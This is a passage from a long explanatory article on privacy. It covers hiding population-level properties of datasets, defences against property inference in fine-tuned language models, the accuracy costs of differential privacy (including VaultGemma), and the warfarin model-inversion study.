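Δ is the most that the expected answer can change when the secret changes, and V is how much the answer varies by chance when the secret stays the same. If the result is zero or negative, the owner can publish the exact answer.

Suppose the hospital wants to publish its patients' average age but hide whether 10% or 12% of them have diabetes. If diabetics average 60 years and other patients 45, the expected average is 46.5 in one case and 46.8 in the other, so Δ is 0.3. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, c is about 3.8. If ages within each group have a standard deviation of 20 years, the average for 10,000 patients has a standard deviation of only 0.2 years, so the hospital has to add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.1 years. That is many times the noise differential privacy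 at ε = 1 would need for an average over so many people, but the published figure is still accurate enough for most purposes. An average over only 100 patients would have a standard deviation of 2 years, which is already enough to hide a difference of 0.3 without added noise.

So this approach works well when the published figure has little to do with the secret. The owner has to know how little. Zhang and colleagues give an example with four people and two yes-or-no facts. Put in the hospital's terms, the hospital publishes how many of the four smoke and hides how many have diabetes. The right amount of noise depends on what it assumes about the link between the two:

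| Assumed chance of smoking, for diabetics and for others | Noise scale |
|---|---|
| between 40% and 60% | 1/ε |
| between 30% and 70% | 2/ε |
| anything from 0% to 100% | 4/ε |

The noise in the last row equals what differential privacy would require to protect all four people as a group. The reduction in noise comes entirely from the assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds as stated if the assumption is wrong.

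For the distributional kind, Zhang and colleagues use a diagram of which attributes influence which. For example, a school wants to hide the distribution of its pupils' family income. In the diagram, income is closely linked to exam scores but linked to height only through gender. If gender reveals little enough about income, the school can publish the exact number of pupils taller than 5 feet 6 inches. But it has to add noise to the number who are that tall and also scored above 1,300 on the SAT.

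### Distribution privacy

Kawamoto and Murakami (2018), in *Local Obfuscation Mechanisms for Hiding Probability Distributions*, had a different attacker in mind. Someone uses a phone to look up nearby shops and doesn't want a burglar who sees the request to learn whether they are at home. The secret is not the exact location but which of two distributions it came from: places where people are when at home, or places where they are when out. The phone sends an altered location y, and the condition is

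p(y | home) ≤ e^ε · p(y | out),

and the same with the two swapped. A burglar who starts with even odds, and who knows both distributions and how the phone alters locations, can then be right at most 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1.

Ordinary noise can hide a population property, but the amount needed grows with the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the farthest any piece of probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, hiding whether someone is at home or out at the shops takes a lot of noise if they live far from the shops. Kawamoto and Murakami suggest sending a slightly blurred true location along with several random dummy ones. The service still returns shops near the user, and the dummies hide whether the user is out, but the user's location itself gets only weak protection. In a follow-up, *Local Distribution Obfuscation via Probability Coupling*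 (2019), they show that for a looser kind of guarantee the noise can grow with the Earth mover's distance, which depends on the average move rather than the longest.

Chen and Ohrimenko apply the same condition to a whole dataset. In their example, a government wants to publish a census summary but hide the proportion of low earners. It decides how precisely an attacker may learn the proportion, then makes any two proportions closer together than that hard to tell apart from the summary. They need only the distribution of the published figures for each value of the secret, rather than the full set of relationships between attributes that Zhang and colleagues use.

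If changing the secret merely shifts that distribution, it is enough to match the noise to the size of the shift. Chen and Ohrimenko also try a finer version. It adds noise only in the direction in which the figures move when the secret changes, and it subtracts the variation that is there anyway. They tested both on samples of 100 people from the Adult census data. The release consisted of five figures: average age, years of education and weekly hours, and the numbers of women and of people who had never married. The secret was whether 45% or 55% of the sample earned more than $50,000. This is the average error of the whole release, measured as a straight-line distance across the five figures, at δ = 0.001:

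| Mechanism | ε = 0.2 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy for all 100 people as a group | 7,395 | 1,540 | 293 |
| Noise matched to the shift | 177 | 35 | 7.1 |
| Noise in one direction, less existing variation | 70 | 13 | 1.2 |

The improvement over group privacy is large, but the figures are still inaccurate. An error of 35 across five figures is about 16 for each, so an average age of 38 could easily come out as 54. At ε = 0.1, the accuracy of the attack described earlier fell from 75% to nearly 50%. Error is roughly proportional to 1/ε, so at that setting it would be about twice as large as at ε = 0.2, and the average age could come out as 190.

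Much of this noise is a safety margin. At ε = 1, the formula makes the noise 3.8 times as large as the shift, which limits anyone guessing between the two proportions to about 55% accuracy. A hospital that cares about an attacker's success rate rather than ε itself could therefore use a setting ten times looser than the one that brought the attack to near 50%.

Real data won't match the assumed distributions exactly. Chen and Ohrimenko show that if the true and assumed probabilities of every outcome differ by a factor of at most e^λ, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + 2λ, with some increase in δ. This result is useful only if the data owner can estimate λ.

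### Limiting a guess

Lin and colleagues think that definitions requiring whole distributions to look alike are too strict. To hide a hospital's average bill under such a definition, the release must also blur the spread of bills and everything else that might differ between hospitals. Their definition, summary statistic privacy, limits the chance that an attacker guesses the secret to within a chosen tolerance. The attacker knows the mechanism, has some prior belief about the secret and has unlimited computing power. The secret could be a video company's average daily traffic, or a cloud provider's mix of server types, which is a business secret that no single record contains.

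One mechanism hides a population property by rounding it. Suppose an outsider believes that the share of diabetics in a hospital's data is equally likely to be anywhere from 8% to 16%, and the hospital wants to prevent guesses within half a point of the true share. Before any release, the outsider's best guess succeeds one time in eight. The hospital divides the range into two bins, 8% to 12% and 12% to 16%, and publishes data adjusted so that the share is at the middle of its bin, either 10% or 14%. The outsider's best guess now succeeds one time in four, and the published share is off by at most 2 points.

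Lin and colleagues prove that no mechanism can do much better. If an attacker may succeed with probability at most T, the worst distortion of the data must exceed

(⌈1/T⌉ − 1) · 2γ · tolerance,

where the brackets mean rounding up and γ converts a change in the secret into a change in the data. For a yes-or-no attribute γ is ½, so with T at one in four and a tolerance of half a point, the distortion must exceed 1.5 points. Rounding costs 2.

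Rounding can fail to hide the share from an outsider who already knows something about it. For example, 10% and 12% fall into different bins, so an outsider who knows that the share is one of the two can tell which from the rounded value.

Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024), in *Statistic Maximal Leakage*, remove the prior by taking the worst one. The measure is

log max P(attacker guesses the secret after the release) / P(best guess before it),

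where the maximum is over every prior belief and every way of guessing. Maximal leakage, described earlier, covers every secret that depends on the data. This version covers one named secret, so a mechanism can concentrate its distortion there. For the two-bin rounding the ratio is 2, or 1 bit. That matches both cases above, the rise from one in eight to one in four and the rise from one half to certainty.

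A guarantee in this form still holds after any later processing of the release, and the total leakage from successive releases is at most the sum of their individual leakages. The guarantee also does not depend on what the owner knows about correlations. In the funnel example, publishing the season leaked nothing about the share because the two were unrelated. Under Wang and colleagues' measure, the same release leaks 1 bit, because the worst prior allows for readmissions that peak in winter only when the share is 12%. This is too strict for an owner who is sure of the correlations, but useful for one who isn't.

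Calculating the measure is computationally intractable in general, but fast for mechanisms without randomness, such as rounding. On a real table of data, Wang and colleagues found that rounding distorted the released data less than either a mechanism for attribute privacy or one for ordinary maximal leakage.

### Resampling the training data

These definitions suit a short list of published figures. They are harder to apply to a trained model or a collection of text, because nobody can write down how either depends on the secret. Most practical defences for these cases are supported by experiments rather than guarantees.

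The oldest method is to change the share in the training data to some public value. If 30% of 6,500 conversations come from women, the hospital can delete conversations with men at random until the share is 50%, then train the model on the rest. The model's training data then no longer have the true share. Because whole conversations are deleted, the shares of traits correlated with being a woman shift too.

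The size of the remaining dataset can reveal the original share. The hospital in this example would keep 1,950 conversations with women and 1,950 with men. Anyone who learns that it trained on 3,900 out of 6,500 can work out that the original share was 30% or 70%. The hospital can avoid this by always cutting the dataset to the same fixed size.

Deletion also discards data, and it discards the most when the property is rare. Huang and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on defences, tested this on the medical calculation problems mentioned earlier, from MedCalc-Bench. Each training set had 3,000 problems, and the public target for the share that use the kidney formula was 5%. When the true share is 3%, reaching 5% by deletion means discarding 1,200 of the 3,000 problems. Averaged over three true shares, resampling reduced the model's accuracy from 37.4% to 34.9%. The model had scored 17.1% before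 fine-tuning, so resampling removed about an eighth of the gain from fine-tuning.

Deleting or masking only the obvious signs of a property doesn't hide it. A hospital that removed every mention of diabetes from its notes would still leave in the ages, diets and prescriptions that are correlated with it.

### Steering a fine-tuned model

Resampling requires the original data and a new training run, so it is inconvenient once a model is in use. Huang and colleagues propose training the finished model further to change what it writes, using two methods that developers normally apply to make models helpful or polite.

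Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts to make it more likely to write the preferred text in each pair. Huang and colleagues had the fine-tuned model write patients' messages and labelled each by the patient's gender. If fewer than half came from women, they marked the women's messages as preferred. Otherwise, they marked the men's. They needed at most a few hundred pairs, and training took less than half an hour on two graphics processors.

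In each round of GRPO, the reinforcement learning method mentioned earlier, the model writes a batch of 500 messages and earns a reward for each one that moves the batch towards the target share. Training stops when the share is within three percentage points of the target. It took two to five hours on four processors.

The comparison also includes raising the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words. The table gives results for chat-completion mode, where the earlier attacks worked best. The attack columns show the average error in the estimated share of women in ChatDoctor, in percentage points. As before, always guessing 50% gives an error of 13. The last column shows accuracy on MedCalc-Bench.

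| Defence | Attack by sampling | Attack by word counts | Medical calculations right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3.3 | 37.4% |
| Resampling | 13.9 | 13.4 | 34.9% |
| Temperature | 9.2 | 28.9 | 30.9% |
| DPO | 17.4 | 6.9 | 36.8% |
| GRPO | 13.6 | 8.2 | 37.0% |

DPO and GRPO preserved nearly all the accuracy and defeated the attack that counts women among the generated texts. They only partly defeated the attack that uses word frequencies, whose errors of 7 and 8 points were about halfway between its error with no defence and the error of a blind guess. Resampling was the only defence that reduced both attacks to the level of guessing without making the text worse.

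The accuracy column is less informative than it looks. The attacks on MedCalc-Bench barely beat guessing even without a defence, so there was little leakage to prevent. On ChatDoctor, where there was a real leak, the quality score compares the model's answers with doctors' answers. It was 0.841 without a defence, 0.842 with DPO and 0.841 with GRPO. But the model scored 0.846 before any fine-tuning, so the score hardly depends on what the model learned from the conversations and could easily miss some loss of that knowledge.

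The error of 17.4 under DPO is larger than a blind guess would give. The most likely explanation is that the training overshot, so that models trained on few women wrote as women slightly more often than models trained on many. Word counts also suggest this. On prompts that the defence had not trained on, the frequency of "his" had a correlation of −0.93 with the share of women before the defence and +0.54 after it. An attacker who knew about the overshoot could reverse the estimate to infer the share of women.

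Changing the prompt weakened the defence too. Huang and colleagues tried four new openings, some close rewordings and others story-like, such as a patient walking into a clinic. The average error of the sampling attack was 7.6 points with GRPO and 11.7 with DPO, compared with 4.2 for the undefended model. With one story-like opening, the attack estimated the GRPO model's share to within 4.6 points. The frequency of "her" still had a correlation above 0.9 with the true share under both methods.

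The choice of target also matters, because a target close to the true share can make the attack more accurate. One test used the diagnoses from the earlier attacks and set a target of 5% for both digestive disorders, whose true share was 12.7%, and mental disorders, whose true share was 5.1%. The defence worked for digestive disorders, raising the attack's error from 0.8 points to 4.1 with DPO and 4.9 with GRPO. For mental disorders, it lowered the error from 2.9 points to 0.6 and 1.3, respectively. This does no harm if the attacker knows that the target is a public statistic unrelated to the data, but otherwise the defence reveals roughly the true share.

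Both of these attacks use only the text that a model writes. Raising the temperature leaves the model's parameters untouched, and anyone who runs the model can lower it. DPO and GRPO do change the parameters, but only enough to shift the output, and the fine-tuned model presumably still holds much of what it learned. Huang and colleagues did not test an attacker who examines the parameters, which is possible whenever the owner publishes them, or one who applies the same defence to shadow models. Applying the defence to shadow models alone fully restored the attack against differentially private classifiers.

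### Rewriting shared text

Sometimes the owner wants to share the conversations themselves. Wang, Lin and Fanti (2026), in *QuanText*, extend rounding to this case:

1. A language model labels each private text with the attributes that matter, such as topic, stance and sentiment for a set of tweets.
2. The owner uses a similar public dataset to construct a number of candidate distributions for these attributes.
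3. The owner finds the candidates closest to the true distribution and picks one of them at random.
4. A language model rewrites the texts so that together they follow the chosen distribution. It reuses phrases from the originals and changes as few attributes as possible.

A tweet that welcomes action on climate change might thus become one that complains about it, and still mention "clean energy".

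The strength of the protection depends on the number of candidates divided by the number the owner picks from. If there are 12 candidates and the owner picks from the nearest 3, this ratio is 4. When the texts have a single relevant attribute, an attacker's chance of guessing the secret can rise by at most that factor, whatever the attacker believed before. The proof assumes that the language model rewrites perfectly and that writing style reveals nothing. If style depends on content, the limit weakens by a further factor, which Wang and colleagues say is hard to estimate.

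The limit quickly becomes very loose with several attributes. For the tweets, the owner has to choose eleven distributions, one of topics and then one of stances and one of sentiments for each of five topics. The ratio applies to each choice, so at a ratio of 2 the guarantee allows the chance of a correct guess to rise by a factor of 2¹¹, or 2,048. Wang and colleagues specify the secret shares to a hundredth of a percentage point, which leaves about 10,000 possible values. An attacker with no idea of the share could therefore go from a 0.01% chance of guessing it to about 20%. At a ratio of 3 or more, the guarantee does not limit this attacker's chance at all.

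The measured results are better than the guarantee. Wang and colleagues shared 3,000 tweets, and the attacker used a language model to label each one, then counted the labels. When the ratio fell from 12 to 2, the attacker's error on the share of tweets about abortion rose from about 1 percentage point to about 10, and a combined score for text quality fell from 0.85 to 0.77. With the raw tweets, the error was almost zero. The researchers also generated text with two differentially private methods at ε between 1 and 4, but the attacker's error stayed low at every setting, and the quality was worse than QuanText's at ratios up to 8. Results on 600 ChatDoctor conversations were similar.

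Three language models agreed fairly well on which defences worked best, but they all carried out the same simple attack. Someone who knows how QuanText works could look for traces of the original in the reused phrases, or work out which true distributions would lead to the published one. The quality score also needs some caution, because it measures how closely the new texts resemble the old ones as a collection, not whether any of them is true. Some of the rewritten patients will have a diagnosis the real patient never had. A researcher could use such a dataset to train a chatbot to sound like a doctor, but would be unwise to use it to study which symptoms go with which disease.

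### Secrets the task depends on

All these defences protect only properties that someone chose in advance. A hospital that steers its model towards an even balance of women and men has not protected the share of smokers in its data. It can add smokers to the list, but it cannot list every property, and an attacker can try to infer any that it leaves out.

A more basic obstacle is that the property may be part of the task. Suppose the hospital trains a model to predict who has diabetes, and hides the fact that 12% of its patients have it by resampling the data until half are diabetic. The model will then estimate a 50% risk for a patient whose risk is the average 12%. A doctor could easily correct the estimate using the true share, but the hospital would have to reveal it. Otherwise, the predictions remain badly wrong.

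The funnel has the same limit. When the share is both the secret and all that readers want from a release, keeping R bits of useful information leaks R bits of the secret. The season in the earlier example could be published without leaking the secret only because it was unrelated to diabetes.

Keeping a population property secret can also hide information the public ought to see. Huang and colleagues warn that their defence could conceal demographic biases in training data. For example, if a company trained a medical model almost entirely on data from men, it could use the defence to make the model's output suggest that half the patients were women.

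These methods would not help Ms K. The hospital could use any of them to hide from her insurer how many of its obese patients over 70 have diabetes, but that would also hide the figure from a health authority that wanted it to decide where to screen for the disease.

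## What does each kind of protection cost in accuracy?

The accuracy lost by protecting one record shrinks as a dataset grows, but the accuracy lost by hiding a fact about the population stays about the same.

For a mean of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the share of the hospital's patients with diabetes, the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4/(εn). The sampling error, which comes from treating the patients as a sample of the district, has a standard deviation of about 0.32/√n at a true rate of 12%. With ten times as many patients, the noise falls by a factor of 10 but the sampling error falls by a factor of only about 3.

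The table compares protecting one patient at ε = 0.1 with hiding the gap between 10% and 12%, which required noise of 2.8 percentage points in the earlier example. The last two columns show how many patients would be needed to get an equally accurate share without noise.

| Patients | Sampling error | Noise protecting one patient | Equivalent patients, one protected | Equivalent patients, gap hidden |
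|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 points | 1.4 points | 350 | 117 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 points | 0.14 points | 8,400 | 130 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 points | 0.014 points | 98,100 | 132 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 points | 0.0014 points | 998,100 | 132 |

At ε = 0.1, protecting each patient reduces accuracy by no more than losing about 1,900 patients would, and at ε = 1 by no more than losing about 19. Hiding the gap makes a million records no more informative than 132, although the loss is smaller for releases that have little to do with the share, such as the average age.

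Randomised response falls between these cases. Each patient adds their own noise, so the noise in the total grows with the number of patients. With the coin flips described earlier, the error is about 2.8 times the sampling error regardless of the number of patients, so the survey needs eight times as many patients to be as accurate as one that collects true answers. In return, patients don't have to trust the hospital with their true answers.

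### Training a language model

DP-SGD clips gradients to a fixed length, say 1, but the total length of the noise it adds grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Larger batches help because the noise in the average shrinks in proportion to the batch size. VaultGemma, a language model that Google released in September 2025, has about a billion parameters and used batches of about 518,000 sequences. At its settings, the noise in each step had a length of about 0.04. With batches of 1,024, the same noise would have had a length of about 19, far longer than the clipped gradient.

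Google's researchers planned the training using results from *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025). McKenna's team trained versions of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise. They then fitted a function that predicts a model's error from its size, training time and noise level.

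McKenna and colleagues found that the best model for a given amount of computing is usually at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without. With 10²² arithmetic operations, it has about 100 million parameters instead of about 10 billion. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the error levelled off at about 10²⁰ operations, and only data from more people or a larger ε would reduce it further. They estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people at ε of about 10, which is a weak privacy guarantee.

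*VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for its model. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. If a patient's notes filled ten sequences, the guarantee for the patient would weaken to ε = 20. The sampling procedure could also include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. The 13 trillion training tokens make up roughly 13 billion sequences, so δ is about one divided by the number of records, although the usual advice is to keep it far below that. This matters less than it would for a faulty program that sometimes prints a whole record, because Gaussian noise does not fail that way.

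Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that in practice the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many.

The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a similar-sized model trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2, which dates from 2019. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

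| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google summarises the gap as about five years of progress. Part of it may come from Gemma 3's newer training data and methods. The scores differ most on general knowledge, as one would expect if private training makes it hard to learn facts that appear only a few times. In return, VaultGemma did not reproduce any of about a million training passages when given their first 50 tokens, while every earlier Gemma model reproduced some.

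### Facts, fluency and fine-tuning

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured the loss of factual knowledge more directly. They had models write encyclopedia articles from a title, split each article into claims, and used another language model to check the claims against the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were rated as supported, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which had the same mix of training data but twice as many parameters, and 39.1% for GPT-2, which had probably seen none of the articles.

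They also fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its original training data. The table shows the percentage of claims the check supported.

| Training | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
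| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Private fine-tuning therefore lost most or all of the small gain, even at values of ε that most researchers consider weak protection. It did not noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge. In a small test, human checkers found support for 54% of the claims in the better articles without differential privacy and 32% at ε = 16.

Ramesh and colleagues traced the errors to flatter predictions, because the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, some of them false. In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on thirty invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none. The thresholds will differ for larger datasets, but they suggest that a private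 model needs far more repetition to learn a fact than an ordinary one.

Private fine-tuning appears to reduce model quality much less by other measures. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. *PrivMedChat* (2026) fine-tuned a medical chatbot, which reduced its perplexity from 37.3 to 20.0 without differential privacy and to between 24.3 and 25.3 with it. At ε = 7, two scores of how closely its answers resembled doctors' answers did not differ significantly from those of the non-private model. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on clinical notes and found that perplexity rose from 26.6 at ε = 6.4 to 33.1 at ε = 0.2, a fairly small increase for a much stronger guarantee.

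These scores should be read with caution because Ramesh and colleagues found that private models often had better perplexity than ordinary ones on science articles but produced more false claims. A hospital that checked only whether its chatbot sounded like a doctor could miss the main loss of accuracy.

Pre-training on public data remains the best way to reduce the loss of accuracy, and the choice of public data matters too. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) uses some of the private records to choose the mix of public data. With a total ε of 1, its models were about as good as models whose mix was chosen without privacy protection. For a collection of company emails, using private records to choose the mix helped more than keeping them for fine-tuning. But the guarantee covers only the private records, so anything sensitive in the public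 data is unprotected.

### Small groups

A small group loses more accuracy than a large one under the same ε. Suppose the hospital publishes the diabetes rate for one group of 10,000 patients and another of 100. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points for the large group and 14 for the small one. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) compares the noise with the sampling error, which is also larger for small groups. The ratio of noise to sampling error is proportional to 1/(ε√n), where n is the group size, so it is ten times as large for the group of 100.

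Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov reported in 2019 that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups. In one test, a model that identified the gender of people in photographs was less accurate for Black faces than for White ones, and DP-SGD widened the gap. Gradient clipping probably contributes, because unusual records tend to have long gradients, which clipping shortens the most.

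Later results are more mixed. In 2023, Leonard Berrada and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned extensively pre-trained image classifiers. Their private medical classifiers had no larger gaps between demographic groups than ordinary ones. In a test on the Adult census data that Watson reproduces, a neural network was 84.0% accurate at ε = 0.1 and 84.1% accurate without privacy. The gap between the groups' rates of favourable predictions was 13.6 points with privacy and 13.1 without, a difference well within the error margin. A fairness constraint reduced the gap to 4.8 points and the accuracy to 83.0%.

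However, the private models in *PrivMedChat* tended to predict the most common category, while the non-private ones gave balanced predictions. Large accuracy losses for subgroups are not inevitable, but they are most likely when a model has to learn about a group from a few private records. Pre-training helps if the public data cover that group well.

### The warfarin study

Warfarin is a blood thinner that doctors prescribe to prevent strokes. The right dose can be ten times higher for one patient than for another and depends partly on two genes. Too little may not prevent a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied a model that predicts the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight and other details. They trained it on data from 2,644 patients and asked whether someone could use it in reverse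 to infer a patient's genes.

Their attacker knows the patient's actual dose and some basic details, and can query the model. The attack works like this:

1. List every combination of the unknown details, including the gene variants, that fits what the attacker knows.
2. Run each combination through the model to get a predicted dose.
3. Give more weight to combinations that are common and whose predicted dose is close to the actual one.
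4. Add up the weights for each gene variant and choose the variant with the largest total.

The attack identified one gene variant correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guessing the most common variant. Differential privacy stopped the attack at ε = 1 or below. Fredrikson and colleagues then simulated clinical trials in which the private models set the doses. At ε = 5 or below, which includes every setting that stopped the attack, the risk of strokes, bleeding and death rose to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the standard practice of starting everyone on the same dose.

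However, differential privacy was the wrong tool for protecting this genetic information, because the attack uses the same relationship between genes and dose that makes the model useful. Frank McSherry made this kind of objection in a 2016 blog post, arguing that such attacks exploit statistical facts about the world rather than anyone's presence in the data. Fredrikson and colleagues acknowledge that differential privacy does not explicitly aim to protect attributes such as genes, but note that others had proposed it for similar purposes.

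The results support the objection. The attack was only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients, which is the difference differential privacy is meant to remove. The attack would have achieved most of its 22-point gain over guessing even against someone who had never taken part. It probably failed at ε = 1 because the model had become too inaccurate to capture how genes affect the dose. With a hundred times as many patients, the same ε would require far less noise relative to the signal, so the doses would become safer and the attack would presumably work again.

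The simulated deaths show that a poorly chosen ε can harm patients if nobody tests the resulting model on its intended task. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest that restricting access may be the best answer when privacy and usefulness conflict directly. A hospital could let doctors use the dosing model without publishing it, although the attack requires only query access.

### Where low mutual information helps

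A model that retains little information about its training data cannot do much better on those data than on new data. Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky proved this in 2017. If errors are scored from 0 to 1 and the n training records are independent, the average gap between a model's error on new data and on its training data is at most

√(I(X;Y)/(2n)),

where X is the training data and Y is the model. If the two were independent, the training records would be no different from new ones as far as the model was concerned, and the average gap would be zero.

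With 10,000 records, 1 nat of information limits the gap to 0.7 percentage points. At ε = 0.1, a model can carry at most 50 nats about independent records, so the gap is at most 5 points. At ε = 1, the information limit is 5,000 nats, and the resulting 50-point limit on the gap is too loose to be useful.

In the *LLM-CEG* (2026) experiments, differentially private training improved both privacy and accuracy compared with a badly overfitted language model. The ordinary fine-tuned model had almost memorised its training data and had a perplexity of 180 on general text. Versions trained with differential privacy at ε between 0.5 and 8 had perplexities of 119 to 122 and were much less vulnerable to membership inference. Stopping the ordinary training earlier might have given much of the same improvement.

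The bound limits only the gap between training error and test error. A model that ignores its training data has a gap of zero but may still be wrong half the time on both training and test data.

### Where accuracy requires memorising

Vitaly Feldman showed in 2020 that a model sometimes has to memorise individual records to be as accurate as possible. Many datasets have a long tail of rare types, such as patients with unusual combinations of symptoms. If the training data contain just one patient of some type, the model can learn the right diagnosis for that type only from that record. Feldman counts a diagnosis as memorised if the model is much more likely to get it right when the record is in the training data than when it is not.

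Differential privacy directly limits how much including a patient's record can improve the model's guess at that patient's diagnosis. If the model would guess correctly 10% of the time without the record, then, ignoring δ, it can do so at most 27% of the time with the record at ε = 1, and 11% at ε = 0.1. Suppose 500 of the hospital's 10,000 patients are each the only one of their type, and each type makes up about one in 10,000 future patients. Getting all 500 types wrong would add about 5 percentage points to the error. If no type were that rare, the model would lose little accuracy by not memorizing individual records.

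Ramesh and colleagues explain their findings using a related result that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved for language models. If a model's probabilities match how often facts occur, the rate at which it makes up facts must be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data.

Gavin Brown and colleagues proved in 2021 that some tasks require an accurate model to store even irrelevant details. Suppose each type of patient shares a pattern in a few of their thousand measurements, but nobody knows which few. With only one patient of a type, the learning algorithm cannot distinguish the pattern from that patient's individual quirks, so it must keep nearly all the measurements to recognise the next patient of that type. Every sufficiently accurate model for such a task contains almost all the information about a large part of its training data. Limiting the mutual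 information between the model and its training data to well below that amount therefore makes the model less accurate.

Idan Attias and colleagues showed in 2024 that, for a standard class of optimisation problems with many parameters, any learner whose error is within α of the best possible must retain information about its training data in proportion to at least 1/α², so halving α quadruples the minimum. The number of records needed also grows in proportion to 1/α². A learner that uses no more records than it needs must therefore retain at least a constant average amount of information per record, even as the number of records grows. As a result, bounds like Xu and Raginsky's cannot fully explain why these learners do well on new data.

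Neither theorem rules out accurate private learning, because the limit on information under differential privacy grows with the number of records. The limit is ε²/2 nats per record when records are independent, so a private learner can get the information it needs by using many more records. At ε = 0.1, that could mean on the order of a hundred times as many. A fixed mutual-information budget for the whole dataset does not grow with the number of records, so the information needed for accurate learning can exceed it.

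### Comparing guarantees fairly

An ε of 1 and a mutual-information budget of 1 nat are not directly comparable, because ε limits how much any one record can affect the output, whatever the dataset, while the mutual-information budget limits how much the output reveals about a whole dataset drawn from an assumed distribution.

Suppose a hospital draws a random half of its 10,000 patients, counts the diabetics among them and adds Laplace noise of scale 10. Mr A has diabetes, and an attacker who has the full patient list wants to know whether the hospital drew him. The noise gives differential privacy with ε = 0.1, which caps the attacker's success rate at 52.5%. The same release carries about half a nat of information about which patients were drawn, from which the PAC privacy theorem gives a cap of about 95%. The attacker's actual success rate is about 51%, or 52.4% if they know everyone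 else who was drawn. Both caps are correct, but the differential privacy cap is much closer to the actual rate. For a release that depends on the data in a complicated way, differential privacy may give the looser cap, or none.

A fair comparison therefore needs to hold three things fixed:

- The secret has to be the same. A guarantee about which records the hospital drew does not protect a diagnosis that every sample reveals.
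- The attacker has to have the same knowledge, including what they know about other people's records and the population.
- The releases have to be equally accurate for their purpose, so that one can compare how well the attacker does. Alternatively, one can fix the attacker's success rate and compare the accuracy.

Do and Alabi (2026), in *Diffusion Sensitivity Geometry and Strong Duality for Optimal Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs*, show that an exact comparison is possible when all the definitions protect one record and the release has Gaussian noise. A single quantity then determines every guarantee: how far one record can move the release, measured in standard deviations of the noise. For a yes-or-no record, this also determines Cuff and Yu's version of mutual information, in which the attacker knows all the other records. Their formulas give these equivalents for the same amount of noise:

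| Largest shift from one record | ε at δ = 1/100,000 | Information about the record | Best attacker right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 0.34 | 0.001 nats | 52% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 2.0 | 0.03 nats | 60% |
| 1 standard deviation | 4.4 | 0.11 nats | 69% |

Each row describes one mechanism, so its accuracy is the same under every definition. Do and Alabi provide a method that finds the Gaussian noise with the smallest error for a given shift and proves that it is optimal. The table doesn't cover the information in the whole dataset, which PAC privacy limits.

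Do and Alabi developed this for diffusion models, which generate images by repeatedly removing noise. The ideal denoiser is a weighted average of the training images, with the most weight on those closest to the current noisy image. If one level of privacy noise has to protect the answer to every possible query, more training data do not reduce the level needed, because an attacker can choose a query for which one unusual image outweighs all the others, however many there are. The loss of accuracy therefore shrinks with n for an average that weighs everyone equally, but not for every useful release.

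For most machine-learning models, no formula gives the accuracy cost of privacy, so researchers have to compare methods by experiment. Zhao, Kaafar and Kourtellis (2020), in *Not one but many Tradeoffs*, tested private classifiers with the same range of ε, attacks and accuracy measure. Some methods added noise to the data, others during training or to the finished model. The point at which attacks began to fail depended more on the method and the loss of accuracy than on ε.

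The result can also depend on the choice of baseline. In 2024, Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr re-examined five defences without formal guarantees, using stronger attacks and looking at the most vulnerable records instead of the average. They found that earlier tests had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten. None of the five defences did as well as DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy, even though this version of DP-SGD used too little noise for its formal guarantee to be meaningful.
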